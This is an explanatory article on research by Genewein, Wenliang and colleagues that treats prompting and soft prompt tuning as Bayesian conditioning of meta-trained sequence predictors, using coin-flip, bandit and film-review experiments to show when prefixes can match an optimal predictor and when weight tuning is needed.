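# Tim Genewein and colleagues on prompting and prompt tuning as Bayesian conditioning

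## Why a trained sequence predictor can be treated as Bayesian

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions for a given input. After training, one can fit the model to a particular job either by changing the weights again or by leaving them alone and putting a prompt in front of the input. Prompting often works well, but engineers have mostly found out by trial and error what it can and cannot do.

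Tim Genewein, Li Kevin Wenliang, Jordi Grau-Moya, Anian Ruoss, Laurent Orseau and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind treat prompting as a problem in probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. The paper appeared online on 22 May 2025 and was presented later that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They ask when a prompt can make a pretrained model predict a new target as well as any predictor could, and when that requires changing the model's weights. Their answer depends on the claim that a network that learns to predict sequences from many different sources ends up behaving like a Bayesian predictor, which conditions on the prompt as evidence.

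### Tasks and their mixture

In the paper, a task is a probability distribution over sequences. For example, flipping a coin that lands heads 30% of the time is one task, and flipping one that lands heads 60% of the time is another. A parameter $\tau$ labels the task. For a coin, $\tau$ is its bias, the probability of heads. $P(x_{1:N}\mid\tau)$ is the probability that task $\tau$ produces the sequence $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and the task distribution $P(\tau)$ gives the probability of drawing each task.

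Suppose someone draws a task from $P(\tau)$, keeps it secret and generates a sequence from it. For an observer who knows only the task distribution, the probability of the sequence is an average over tasks:

$$\xi(x_{1:N}) = \int P(x_{1:N}\mid\tau)\,P(\tau)\,d\tau$$

This mixture $\xi$ looks like a static average, but it adapts to data. To see that, ask it for the next token only. Write $x_{<n}$ for everything before token $n$, divide $\xi(x_{1:n})$ by $\xi(x_{<n})$, apply Bayes' rule, and the result is

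$$\xi(x_n\mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)\,P(\tau\mid x_{<n})\,d\tau$$

Every task still contributes a prediction, but its weight is now the posterior $P(\tau\mid x_{<n})$ instead of the prior $P(\tau)$. The posterior is proportional to $P(x_{<n}\mid\tau)\,P(\tau)$, so a task gains weight when it assigns high probability to the sequence so far. A predictor that combines the tasks' predictions with these weights is the Bayesian predictor for the task distribution.

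Suppose a box holds two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.25 and one with probability 0.75, and someone draws one at random. Before any flip, the Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2. After one head, the 0.75 coin is three times as likely as the other to be the one drawn, so the probability of heads on the next flip rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. After a second head, the 0.75 coin is nine times as likely, and the probability rises to 0.7.

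### What minimising log loss does

Nobody has to program these updates. Genewein and colleagues obtain them through meta-training, a loop of four steps:

1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Draw a task $\tau$ from $P(\tau)$.
3. Generate one or more sequences from that task.
4. Change the weights by one gradient step so as to reduce the log loss on those sequences.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to each flip's outcome, summed over the sequence. With natural logarithms, an outcome assigned probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one assigned 0.1 adds 2.3. The network never receives $\tau$, so it can lower the loss only by using the earlier flips.

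Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, gave an intuitive explanation of why this works. The loop produces training data that Bayes' rule has, in effect, already filtered. Suppose the tasks are coins, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. One third of all sequences then start with two heads and one quarter start with three, so three in four of the sequences that start with two heads continue with another. The proportion is this high because coins that favour heads produce more of those sequences. A network that matches the frequencies in its training data will therefore give heads a probability of 3/4 after two heads. This is exactly the posterior-weighted average of the coins' biases, and the network can produce it without explicitly calculating a posterior.

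The general argument is short. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$. Drawing a task and then a sequence from it amounts to drawing a sequence from $\xi$, so training minimises the expected log loss under $\xi$. Compare that with the expected log loss of $\xi$ itself, where $x$ stands for a whole sequence and each sum runs over all possible sequences:

$$-\sum_{x}\xi(x)\log \pi_\theta(x) \;-\; \Big(-\sum_{x}\xi(x)\log \xi(x)\Big) \;=\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

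The quantity on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\xi$ to the network, which is the average extra log loss from predicting with $\pi_\theta$ when the sequences come from $\xi$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The second term on the left does not contain $\theta$, so lowering the network's log loss lowers the divergence by the same amount, and the Bayesian predictor is the unique minimizer.

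A real network reaches that minimum under two conditions. Some setting of the weights has to represent the Bayesian predictor (realizability), and training has to find that setting (convergence). Neither condition follows from the equation, and in practice both hold approximately or not at all.

The divergence is an average under $\xi$, so sequences that are very rare in pretraining barely affect it. A network can therefore score almost perfectly and still behave oddly on inputs from outside its training data. Ortega and colleagues point out that its accuracy on such inputs depends on how well it generalises.

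### The uniform coin

All of the paper's pretraining uses coins whose bias is uniform between 0 and 1, and here the Bayesian predictor has a simple closed form. A particular sequence with $k$ heads in $n$ flips has probability

$$\int_0^1 \tau^k(1-\tau)^{n-k}\,d\tau = \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

Work out the same expression for that sequence with one more head on the end, divide by the original, and almost everything cancels:

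$$P(\text{heads next}\mid k \text{ heads in } n \text{ flips}) = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century. It adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the observed counts. With no data, it gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 8 heads in 10 flips it gives 0.75, and after 80 in 100 about 0.794, so the imaginary flips pull the estimate towards 1/2 less as real flips accumulate.

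The past flips affect the prediction only through $k$ and $n$, so their order makes no difference. A network that implements the rule only has to track these two numbers in its activations, the temporary values it computes while it processes an input. Its predictions adapt while its weights stay the same from flip to flip, which is in-context learning in about its simplest form.

Before 2025, several groups at DeepMind had checked whether small networks get this far. Ortega and colleagues trained a coin predictor on ten-flip sequences. It had 20 LSTM cells, a recurrent design that carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next. They projected its memory states onto two dimensions and found a lattice very similar to the one the rule requires, with one node for each pair of head and tail counts.

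Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, measured how closely trained networks match exact Bayesian solutions. They trained small LSTM networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit problems, in which an agent learns by playing which of two slot machines pays better. The networks' behaviour was "virtually indistinguishable" from that of the Bayesian solutions. The evidence that the networks and the Bayesian solutions share a mechanism is weaker. When the researchers fitted maps between the memory states of the two systems, the Bayesian solution could simulate the network closely, but the network could not always simulate the Bayesian solution. They suspect that the network keeps separate some histories that a Bayesian predictor treats as the same, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

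A coin whose bias changes at unannounced moments is a harder test, because the predictor must infer both when the bias changed and what it changed to. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks on 256-flip sequences from such coins. (A Transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps its whole input available and uses attention to draw on earlier parts of it.) In the best training runs, the networks nearly matched exact Bayesian algorithms, though the simplest recurrent network had a slightly larger error on one kind of data. Performance dropped on sequences longer than those in training. The same researchers proved that a model with no memory of earlier tokens cannot in general approximate the mixture, however expressive it is, because the posterior weights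 depend on the history.

All of this evidence comes from data sources simple enough to have an exact Bayesian solution, so the trained predictor can be compared with it. Extending the conclusion to large language models therefore needs a separate argument.

### Prompts as evidence

If a network behaves like $\xi$, placing a prefix $s$ in front of its input conditions $\xi$ on $s$, which moves the posterior before the first input token arrives. For the uniform coin, a prefix with $a$ heads and $b$ tails changes the rule to $(k+a+1)/(n+a+b+2)$. A prefix of six heads raises the first predicted probability of heads from 1/2 to 7/8, and the predictor keeps updating from there. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by five of the same six authors, likewise defines prompting as a search for the best conditioning sequence.

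Optimal prompting means finding a prefix that makes the fixed pretrained model predict the target task distribution as well as the Bayesian predictor for that distribution. In theory, if the target is a single task that pretraining covered, some prefix can bring the model's predictions as close to that predictor's as desired.

What counts as a prefix is less obvious than it sounds. The network takes in heads and tails as pairs of numbers, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a first layer, the embedding, maps each pair to a vector of 128 numbers. Nothing in the arithmetic rules out feeding it (0.3, 0.7) or (−5, 12) instead, or skipping the embedding and writing the 128 numbers directly. Genewein and colleagues compare four types of prefix:

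| Prefix | Each element | Search space at length 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prefix | An ordinary token, heads or tails | 64 sequences |
| Probability vectors | Two non-negative numbers that sum to 1 | 6 free numbers |
| Real-valued inputs | Any two real numbers | 12 free numbers |
| Soft Prompting | Any vector in the embedding space | 768 free numbers |

All the prefixes except the hard prefix are soft. A soft prefix need not correspond to any sequence of coin flips, so it has no meaning as evidence under Bayes' rule. The theory therefore strictly covers only hard prefixes, and experiments are needed to find out what soft prefixes can do.

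The tuning objective is the same for all four. Draw $K$ sequences from the target task distribution and choose the prefix that minimises their average log loss:

$$\min_{s_{1:L}}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log P_\theta\big(x^{j}_n \mid s_{1:L},\, x^{j}_{<n}\big)$$

The loss counts only the flips that follow the prefix, and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. For hard prefixes, the researchers tried all 64 sequences. For soft prefixes, they used gradient descent to adjust only the numbers in the prefix. "Prefix tuning" here covers all four methods, though elsewhere it often means one particular technique.

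### The shared experimental set-up

Genewein and colleagues pretrained two small networks: a Transformer with one attention layer, four attention heads and a width of 128, and an LSTM with one hidden layer of the same width. Pretraining used 100-flip sequences from coins with uniformly random biases, for 1,000 gradient steps of 256 sequences each. Tuning took another 1,000 steps of 256 sequences, each 50 flips long and drawn from the target distribution. The main targets are a single coin of bias 0.2 and an even mixture of a 0.2 coin and a 0.8 coin. Prefixes have length 6, except in a control experiment with length 25.

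The researchers compared the prefixes with five kinds of weight tuning. Three change only the embedding, only the output layer (the "unembedding"), or only those two. A fourth changes every weight. The fifth, LoRA, leaves the original weights in place and adds trained low-rank matrices to them. They applied LoRA only to the Transformer's attention layer, with rank 4.

Genewein and colleagues tested every method on the same 2,048 target sequences of 200 flips. These were four times as long as the tuning sequences and twice as long as the pretraining sequences, so the results also show whether a solution still works on longer sequences than those used in training. They repeated each tuning run ten times with different random seeds and report medians and quartiles. Only the tuning varied between repetitions, so the spread does not measure how much separately pretrained networks would differ.

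The researchers measure predictors by regret, which is a predictor's log loss minus that of an oracle given the true task, summed over the sequence and averaged over many sequences. On a coin of bias 0.2, the oracle's loss is about 0.50 per flip in natural logarithms. A predictor that always predicts 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, so its regret grows by 0.19 with every flip and reaches about 9.6 after 50. A predictor can achieve zero regret on a single known coin by always predicting 0.2. When the target contains more than one coin, even the Bayesian predictor for that target has some regret, because the early flips leave the coin's identity uncertain. The researchers therefore computed the exact Bayesian predictor for each target and plotted its regret next to the networks'. A method counts as optimal when its regret matches that curve.

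## One coin: when a prompt can work, and why it is hard to find

Conditioning on a prompt can only shift weight among tasks that the pretrained predictor already covers. From this, Genewein and colleagues derive a condition under which optimal prompting is always possible for an ideal Bayesian predictor:

$$P^{\text{Target}}(\tau)=\delta(\tau=\tau^{\text{Target}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad P^{\text{Pre}}(\tau^{\text{Target}})>0$$

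The equation on the left puts all of the target distribution's probability on one task. The inequality on the right requires that pretraining gave that task nonzero probability. Uniform pretraining gives any exact bias, such as 0.2, a probability of zero, so for continuous biases the inequality must be read as requiring positive density at the target. If both parts hold, a suitable hard prefix exists, though it may have to be long. The condition is not necessary, so some targets that violate it may still allow optimal prompting.

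### Why a long enough prefix works

The proof sketch starts from the tuning objective, where the extra log loss is a KL divergence, as in pretraining. A prefix therefore minimises this loss when the prefixed predictor gives the same probabilities as the target task. This happens when the posterior after the prefix puts nearly all its weight on $\tau^{\text{Target}}$, because the weighted average over tasks then nearly equals the target task's prediction. The proof must still show that some prefix produces such a posterior.

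After uniform pretraining and a prefix of $n$ coin flips with $k$ heads, the posterior over the coin's bias peaks at $k/n$ and has variance at most $1/(4n)$. If a fifth of the flips are heads, the peak stays at 0.2 as the prefix grows, while the standard deviation falls to at most 0.05 after 100 flips and 0.005 after 10,000. The posterior concentrates in the same way under any prior that gives positive probability to every small interval around the observed frequency.

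Laplace's rule shows how far a short prefix gets. The excess loss below is in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.

| Prefix | Probability of heads on the first flip | Expected excess loss on that flip | Probability of heads after one more head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.667 |
| 6 flips, 1 head | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.333 |
| 100 flips, 20 heads | 0.206 | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
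| 1,000 flips, 200 heads | 0.2006 | 0.000001 | 0.2014 |

A six-flip prefix comes closest to 0.2 with one head, and this removes most of the excess loss on the first flip after it. But the posterior is still wide, so one more head moves the prediction to 1/3, while an oracle given the coin's bias stays at 0.2. The extra loss from such swings accumulates over the sequence. A long prefix provides enough evidence that a few unusual flips hardly change the prediction.

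The proof applies to the ideal predictor. A network trained on 100-flip sequences may handle a prefix of several thousand flips badly, so the guarantee holds for the network only to the extent that it still behaves like the Bayesian mixture at that length.

### The experiment with a single coin

When Genewein and colleagues tuned six-element prefixes for a coin of bias 0.2, Soft Prompting reached optimal performance on both the Transformer and the LSTM. The best of the 64 hard prefixes, the tuned probability vectors and the tuned real-valued inputs all fell short of it. Soft Prompting stayed optimal for 50 flips, the length of a tuning sequence, and was only slightly worse by flip 200. Most of the weight-tuning methods also did very well.

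The failure of the hard prefixes is expected from the arithmetic, since even the exact Bayesian predictor has some regret left after its best six-flip prefix. This is consistent with the positive condition, which guarantees a working hard prefix of sufficient length, but not necessarily of length six.

Soft Prompting searches a far larger space than the other methods. Because the embedding is linear, probability vectors can reach only the line segment between the embedded heads and tails. Real-valued inputs can reach the plane that contains those two points, and Soft Prompting can use all 128 dimensions. It can therefore produce any prefix the other methods can, so its best prefix cannot be worse than theirs.

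Its advantage over the other soft methods depends on the network. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the advantage may arise because the embedding space has many more dimensions than the two-number input. They add that large language models, by contrast, usually have more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in the embedding. The soft methods might therefore rank differently in those models.

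To see what the prefixes do inside the networks, the researchers recorded the LSTM's cell state and the output of the Transformer's attention block. They plotted these activations along the two directions of greatest variation. In the pretrained networks, one direction tracks the number of flips so far and the other tracks the ratio of heads to tails, which together are enough to compute Laplace's rule.

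A prefix changes the network's starting point on this map before the real flips arrive. Some soft prefixes, most visibly the real-valued and Soft Prompting prefixes in the Transformer, put the network in states that ordinary coin flips do not produce. The activations still remained stable as more flips arrived. Genewein and colleagues conclude that soft prefixes use the network's circuitry to inject more information about the target than any hard prefix of the same length can.

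One interpretation is that the six tuned vectors act like hundreds of flips, a fifth of them heads. This would explain the low regret, but the plots show only two dimensions of the activations, and the researchers did not alter the internal states to see whether the predictions changed accordingly. The soft prefix could also make the network largely ignore later flips, which would fit the regret curves equally well because always predicting 0.2 is optimal for this coin. A Bayesian predictor with overwhelming evidence would hardly react to later flips either.

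### Why the best prompt can look wrong

Tuning a soft prefix requires access to the model's embedding space, and the resulting vectors are difficult to interpret. A prompt written in words is a hard prefix, and the existence proof gives little help in finding a short one.

Wenliang and colleagues studied this search on problems small enough for them to try every prompt up to a fixed length. They trained 1,140 networks across six architectures and compared them with Bayesian predictors. All their prompts for these networks were hard prefixes.

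Suppose that pretraining contained only two coins, equally common, with biases of 0.2 and 0.7, and that the target is the 0.7 coin. Ten flips with seven heads look like the natural prompt. The best ten-flip prompt is in fact ten heads. The reason lies in the posterior odds of the two coins after a prompt $s$ with $h$ heads and $t$ tails:

$$\frac{P(\tau=0.7\mid s)}{P(\tau=0.2\mid s)}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.2}\right)^{h}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.8}\right)^{t}=3.5^{\,h}\times 0.375^{\,t}$$

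Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.375. Seven heads and three tails give odds of about 340 to 1, while ten heads give about 276,000 to 1. Pretraining contained no coin with a bias above 0.7, so the predicted probability of heads cannot exceed 0.7, even after ten heads, which would normally suggest a much higher bias. The prompt only has to rule out the 0.2 coin, so it does not have to resemble typical output from the 0.7 coin, which lands heads ten times in a row less than 3% of the time.

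After uniform pretraining, ten heads would be a poor prompt for the same target, because they raise the predicted probability of heads to 11/12. The best prompts contain roughly 70% heads, but the exact mix depends on how many flips the model has to predict. If the prompt can have at most ten flips and the model predicts only one, the best prompt is six heads and two tails, which gives a prediction of exactly (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.7. If the model predicts ten flips, seven heads and three tails work better. The first prediction is then slightly too low, at 0.667, but the two extra flips in the prompt make later predictions change less with each new flip.

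The best prompt also depends on the prior. When Wenliang and colleagues used a pretraining distribution that favoured tails, the best ten-flip prompt for this target had eight heads, which partly offset the bias from pretraining. Users of large language models usually do not know the pretraining distribution, and the researchers see this as one reason effective prompts can look strange.

### Prompt length and the reliability of search

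Several earlier studies of language models had reported that short prompts work better than long ones. The coin experiments suggest that an incomplete search could give the same impression. If the pretraining coins stay at 0.2 and 0.7 but the target prediction for a single flip is 0.6, the best prompt for any length limit from three to nine flips is one tail and two heads, which gives a prediction of 0.611. At a limit of ten, five tails and five heads becomes the best prompt, with a prediction of 0.598, and it remains the best up to a limit of 34. Someone who tried every prompt of up to nine flips would therefore see no benefit from going beyond three.

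The best prompt is half heads even though the target is 60% heads, so the prompt's proportions are a poor guide to the target. The prompt also holds the prediction at 0.6 only briefly. Flips from a 0.6 coin favour the 0.7 coin over the 0.2 coin, so the prediction drifts towards 0.7 as the flips accumulate.

In practice, a prompt search can use only a finite sample of target sequences. Wenliang and colleagues measured how often the prompt that scored best on such a sample was also the best one in theory. After uniform pretraining, the two generally matched more often when the sample had more and longer sequences. After pretraining on the 0.2 and 0.7 coins, more data sometimes made them match less often, even for the exact Bayesian predictor.

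A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose the target is the 0.7 coin, and the prompt is limited to five flips and scored on single flips. Five heads are the best prompt and give a prediction of 0.699, but four heads give 0.697, so the search has to use the sample to distinguish between two nearly identical predictions. With ten target flips, the search picks five heads only if at least seven land heads. The chance of that is 65% by the researchers' formula for this case. With a hundred target flips, at least 70 must land heads, and the chance is only 55%.

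A larger sample brings the chosen prompt closer to the best one in performance. If ten target flips happened to give five heads, the chosen prompt would be one head and one tail, but errors that large become rare with a hundred flips. Picking the exact best prompt from several nearly equal ones remains difficult. Choosing a slightly worse one adds little log loss, but repeated searches can return different prompts, and a researcher who interprets one of them may be explaining an accident of sampling.

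### Expert demonstrations in a bandit game

People often prompt a model with examples of an expert at work. Wenliang and colleagues tested this practice on the two-armed bandit, a game with two slot machines. They generated training data from players of different skill. The most skilled used Thompson sampling, a strategy that uses the evidence so far to draw a plausible payout rate for each machine, then plays the machine with the higher rate. Less skilled players gave less weight to the evidence, and the least skilled chose at random.

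Each training sequence had two parts. A player made eight choices on one pair of arms, and then a player of the same skill made 300 choices on a new pair. The first part therefore gave information about skill but not about which new arm was better. The researchers searched all 65,536 possible prompts, each consisting of eight choices and their rewards, to find the ones that led the model to collect the most reward in the second part.

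They found four equally good prompts, and Wenliang and colleagues write two of them out in their conference slides. In both, the player tries the left arm once and gets nothing, then plays the right arm seven times and wins the first six. The two prompts differ only in whether the seventh play is rewarded, which makes no difference because no choice follows it. The other two prompts swap left and right.

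These prompts are strong evidence of skill, although they contain almost no exploration and so seem an odd model of expert play. One arm looks bad and the other excellent, so a skilled player would almost certainly keep choosing the second, while a player choosing at random would have only a 1 in 128 chance of making the same seven choices. Genuine expert play is often weaker evidence, because an expert keeps switching between arms that give similar rewards, and eight such choices look much like random play.

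Demonstrations from the Thompson sampler led to lower rewards than the optimal prompts, and lower than a handwritten prompt that only exploited one arm. They had to be about four times as long as the optimal prompt to match it. These figures are averages over randomly drawn demonstrations, and a person who picked the clearest examples could do better. Finding the optimal prompt also took a lot of computation. Even with 100,000 simulated games per prompt, the search identified one of the four only about 80% of the time.

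### Film reviews and real language models

Wenliang and colleagues then studied the same questions with text. They fine-tuned two language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and a small version of Google's Gemma 3, on IMDB film reviews. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote candidate prompts of different lengths for positive and negative reviews. The researchers measured how well each candidate helped the fine-tuned models predict real reviews of the intended kind. They called the candidates that scored highest on a set of 25,000 reviews "optimal".

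A search needed about 1,700 reviews to identify an optimal candidate prompt half the time. It rarely succeeded with 250 reviews, and published methods for optimising prompts typically use batches of around 200. The best prompts did not always match the reviews in sentiment. For GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prompts for both positive and negative reviews. Gemma's best prompts were easier to understand and included "Fantastic." and "An easy 1 out of 10."

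The winning prompts averaged about three words, perhaps because longer prompts include details that fit only some films. Praise for the animation, for example, does not help predict a review of a live-action drama. But the candidates were at most about 20 words long and all came from one model, so an untested long prompt might still do better.

The film-review results are also weaker evidence than the coin results they resemble. Nobody knows the exact Bayesian predictor for film reviews, so the researchers could not check whether the odd winning prompts reflect the pretraining distribution, as the all-heads prompt does. Their theory also leaves out the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. A user can ask such an assistant directly for a sequence with 70% ones, but Wenliang and colleagues place that kind of request outside their theory.

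## Two coins and new tasks: when a prompt falls short

A single coin of known bias meets the condition for optimal prompting. Suppose instead that the target is a coin of bias 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely. Uniform pretraining covers both biases, but the optimal predictor for this target starts in a state that assigns probability one half to each of them and zero to every other bias. Genewein and colleagues show that no hard prefix can put the uniform-coin predictor in that state. They also describe a second limit, for tasks unlike anything in pretraining.

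### One peak where the target has two

A prefix with $a$ heads and $b$ tails turns the uniform prior into a posterior proportional to $\tau^a(1-\tau)^b$. The logarithm of that expression is

$$a\log\tau + b\log(1-\tau)$$

Both terms are concave (their graphs never bend upwards), so their sum is concave too. If the posterior had two separate peaks, the graph would have to bend upwards in the dip between them. Every prefix of at least one flip therefore produces a single peak, at $a/(a+b)$. The same argument works for any prior whose logarithm is concave.

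The effect shows up in the predictions. Under the two-coin target, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. If the sequence so far has $d$ more heads than tails, the Bayesian predictor for the target gives

$$P(\text{heads next}) = 0.2 + 0.6\cdot\frac{4^{d}}{4^{d}+1}$$

After one head, the target predictor gives the next flip a 0.68 probability of heads. The pretrained predictor, given a balanced prefix of three heads and three tails, gives 5/9, or about 0.56. After eight heads and two tails, the target predictor gives 0.80 and the prefixed one gives 0.67. The balanced prefix has the right average bias, but it is also evidence for a fair coin, which the target rules out. A hard prefix can only change the constants that Laplace's rule adds to the counts, and the target prediction is a different function of the flips.

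Without a prefix, the pretrained predictor does better, giving heads a probability of 0.67 after one head and 0.75 after eight heads in ten flips. But its regret keeps growing, because it is estimating a bias that could be anywhere between 0 and 1. On either coin, its regret reaches about 1.5 nats over 50 flips and 2.2 over 200. The regret of the Bayesian predictor for the target never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because it only has to identify which of two equally likely coins is being flipped.

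For several such pairs of coins, Wenliang and colleagues searched for the best hard prompt of up to 100 flips for predicting another 100 flips. The last two columns below give the standard deviation of the bias under the target and under the posterior after the best prompt.

| Two equally likely coins | Best prompt | Spread of the target | Spread of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 and 3/5 | 11 heads, 11 tails | 0.100 | 0.100 |
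| 1/3 and 2/3 | 3 heads, 3 tails | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 1 head, 1 tail | 0.250 | 0.224 |
| 1/5 and 4/5 | No prompt | 0.300 | 0.289 |

A prompt cannot reproduce the two peaks, so the best prompt produces a single peak of about the right width to cover both. For coins with biases of 1/5 and 4/5, even the uniform prior is slightly too narrow. Adding balanced flips to the prompt would narrow it further, so the best prompt is empty.

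Wenliang and colleagues suggest getting around this problem by mixing several prompted predictors. One copy of the model could get a long prompt with 20% heads and another a long prompt with 80% heads. A program outside the model would then average their predictions, giving more weight to the copy that had predicted the flips better so far. This program would do the Bayesian updating between the two coins, which no single prompt can set up. Wenliang and colleagues mention the idea in passing and do not test it.

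However, a prompt can also be optimal for a target that contains more than one task. After three heads and three tails, the uniform prior becomes a broad hump centred on 1/2. If the target's biases follow exactly that distribution, those six flips are an optimal prompt. Genewein and colleagues make the stronger claim that only single tasks allow optimal prompting. That claim applies when the posterior has collapsed to a point, as it does after a very long prefix of coin flips.

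### What the networks did with two coins

The proof covers hard prefixes only. Soft prefixes can put a network in states that ordinary flips do not produce, and one of those states might behave like a two-coin predictor.

Genewein and colleagues tuned all four kinds of six-element prefix to the two-coin target, on both the Transformer and the LSTM, and none reached optimal performance. Soft Prompting worked best and improved on the untuned networks, but a clear gap to the Bayesian predictor remained. To check whether six vectors were too few, the researchers repeated the soft-prefix runs with length 25. The longer prefixes helped marginally in some cases but did not close the gap.

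Genewein and colleagues observed this failure in two small networks and with one pretraining distribution. Gradient descent may have missed a better soft prefix, but the same procedure found an optimal six-vector prefix for the single coin, so a generally weak search is unlikely to explain the failure. The soft prefixes failed where, in theory, hard ones must, and Genewein and colleagues take this as a sign that the Bayesian account is useful beyond the cases it strictly covers.

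Tuning every weight made both networks optimal, and LoRA made the Transformer optimal. Three other methods tune only the embedding, only the unembedding, or both, and two of them were enough for the LSTM. These solutions kept working beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. Weight tuning can change how a network updates its internal state and how it turns that state into a prediction, whereas a prefix leaves both rules as pretraining set them. The pretrained networks already track the number of flips and the ratio of heads to tails, which is enough to work out $d$, but they lack the right function from $d$ to a prediction.

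### Priors that make two coins reachable

Genewein and colleagues work through several priors for which the single-peak argument fails. The simplest gives equal weight to two coins, with biases 1/3 and 2/3. A prompt with as many heads as tails is equally likely under both, so the posterior stays an even mixture however long the prompt gets.

More surprisingly, a prompt can produce a two-coin mixture from a continuum of biases if the prior has a gap. Suppose pretraining used every bias from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, but nothing in between. A long balanced prompt is best explained by a bias near 1/2, which this prior excludes. The posterior therefore concentrates at the two edges of the gap, and the predictor comes to behave like one for an even mixture of a 1/3 coin and a 2/3 coin.

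A prompt can also make a predictor less certain than it was. Take a prior with probability 0.01 on a coin that always lands tails and 0.99 on a fair coin. Seven tails in a row have probability 1 under the first coin and 1/128 under the second, so the posterior probability of the always-tails coin is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99/128}\approx 0.56$$

The prompt has turned near-certainty about the coin into almost an even split. This prompt is unusual because the predictor assigns seven tails in a row a probability of less than 2%. Averaged over prompts drawn from the pretraining distribution, conditioning never increases uncertainty about the task. More tails also reduce the uncertainty again, and after twenty, the coin is almost certainly the one that always lands tails.

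Other constructions allow far more targets but require stranger pretraining. In one, every component of the mixture starts with its own fixed string of heads and tails, which encodes a program for some prior over biases, and then predicts flips according to that prior. If no string is the beginning of another, a prompt that consists of one complete string rules out every other component, so the predictor behaves exactly as the encoded prior requires, whether that prior includes two coins or twenty.

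A second construction uses examples instead of programs. Each component divides its sequence into increasingly long segments at fixed points and draws a new sample from one target distribution for each segment. For the two-coin target, it picks one of the two coins again at the start of each segment. A long prompt then contains some segments with about 20% heads and others with about 80%, so the predictor can infer that there are two coins. When a new segment begins, the predictor is again uncertain which coin comes next, as the target requires. The approximation holds only for a limited number of flips, and extending it requires a longer prompt.

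The largest mixture in the analysis comes from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory. It averages over all computable distributions on sequences, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Nobody can compute it exactly, so it serves as an ideal of a universal predictor. The mixture includes the segmented version of every computable target, so the prompt made of segments works here too. Some prompt can therefore bring Solomonoff's predictor as close as desired to any computable distribution. That prompt may need to be extremely long, and its length grows with the accuracy required. It is an open problem whether short prompts could do the same.

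Genewein and colleagues call the program and segment constructions somewhat artificial and unrelated to how developers currently pretrain large models. Even so, the two-coin limit comes from a pretraining distribution in which each sequence has one coin and the coins form a smooth continuum. A richer distribution could remove the limit.

### Tasks outside pretraining

No prompt can make a Bayesian predictor give weight to a task whose prior probability is zero. Genewein and colleagues restrict this second limit to "substantially" novel tasks, which require behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the pretraining mixture. If pretraining draws coin biases uniformly and never includes a bias of exactly 0.2, a coin with that bias is still not substantially novel, because pretraining included coins with almost the same bias.

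A sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails would count as a new task. Every predictor in the uniform-coin mixture treats flips as independent, so each head slightly raises the mixture's predicted probability of heads, even though the next flip is tails. Over a long alternating sequence, the mixture's loss stays at about 0.69 nats per flip or more, while a predictor that had learned the pattern would have almost no loss.

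This distinction is much harder to make for large language models. Nobody has an explicit description of their pretraining distribution, and the models can carry out sophisticated algorithms on their input. A task that looks new may be a combination of familiar ones. Genewein and colleagues ran no experiment on novel tasks and cite earlier work as evidence.

That work is by Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, and its argument starts from the Transformer's architecture, with no mention of priors. An attention layer computes a weighted average over the positions in its input. A prefix takes a share of the weight and scales down the rest equally, so the relative weights on the original input stay the same. If $t_i$ is the layer's output at position $i$ without a prefix, the output with a one-vector prefix is

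$$t_i' = \alpha_i v + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and $v$ is a vector that depends only on the prefix and the fixed weights. The prefix can push the output towards $v$, but it cannot make the layer attend to different parts of the input. In a deeper network, this push can alter attention in later layers, though less freely than changing the weights can.

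Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small Transformers, using a strong form of prefix tuning that inserts trained vectors at every attention layer. They first trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Tuning all the weights then let it sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but tuning a prefix instead left accuracy at 0%. The pretrained model attends to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

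The result was very different when pretraining had included the target. Another small model learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two. The input didn't indicate which task to perform. Without a prefix, the model's accuracy on each task was about 25%, as expected if it spread its predictions evenly over the four. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. This is another example of the positive condition, since the prefix selects one of the pretraining tasks.

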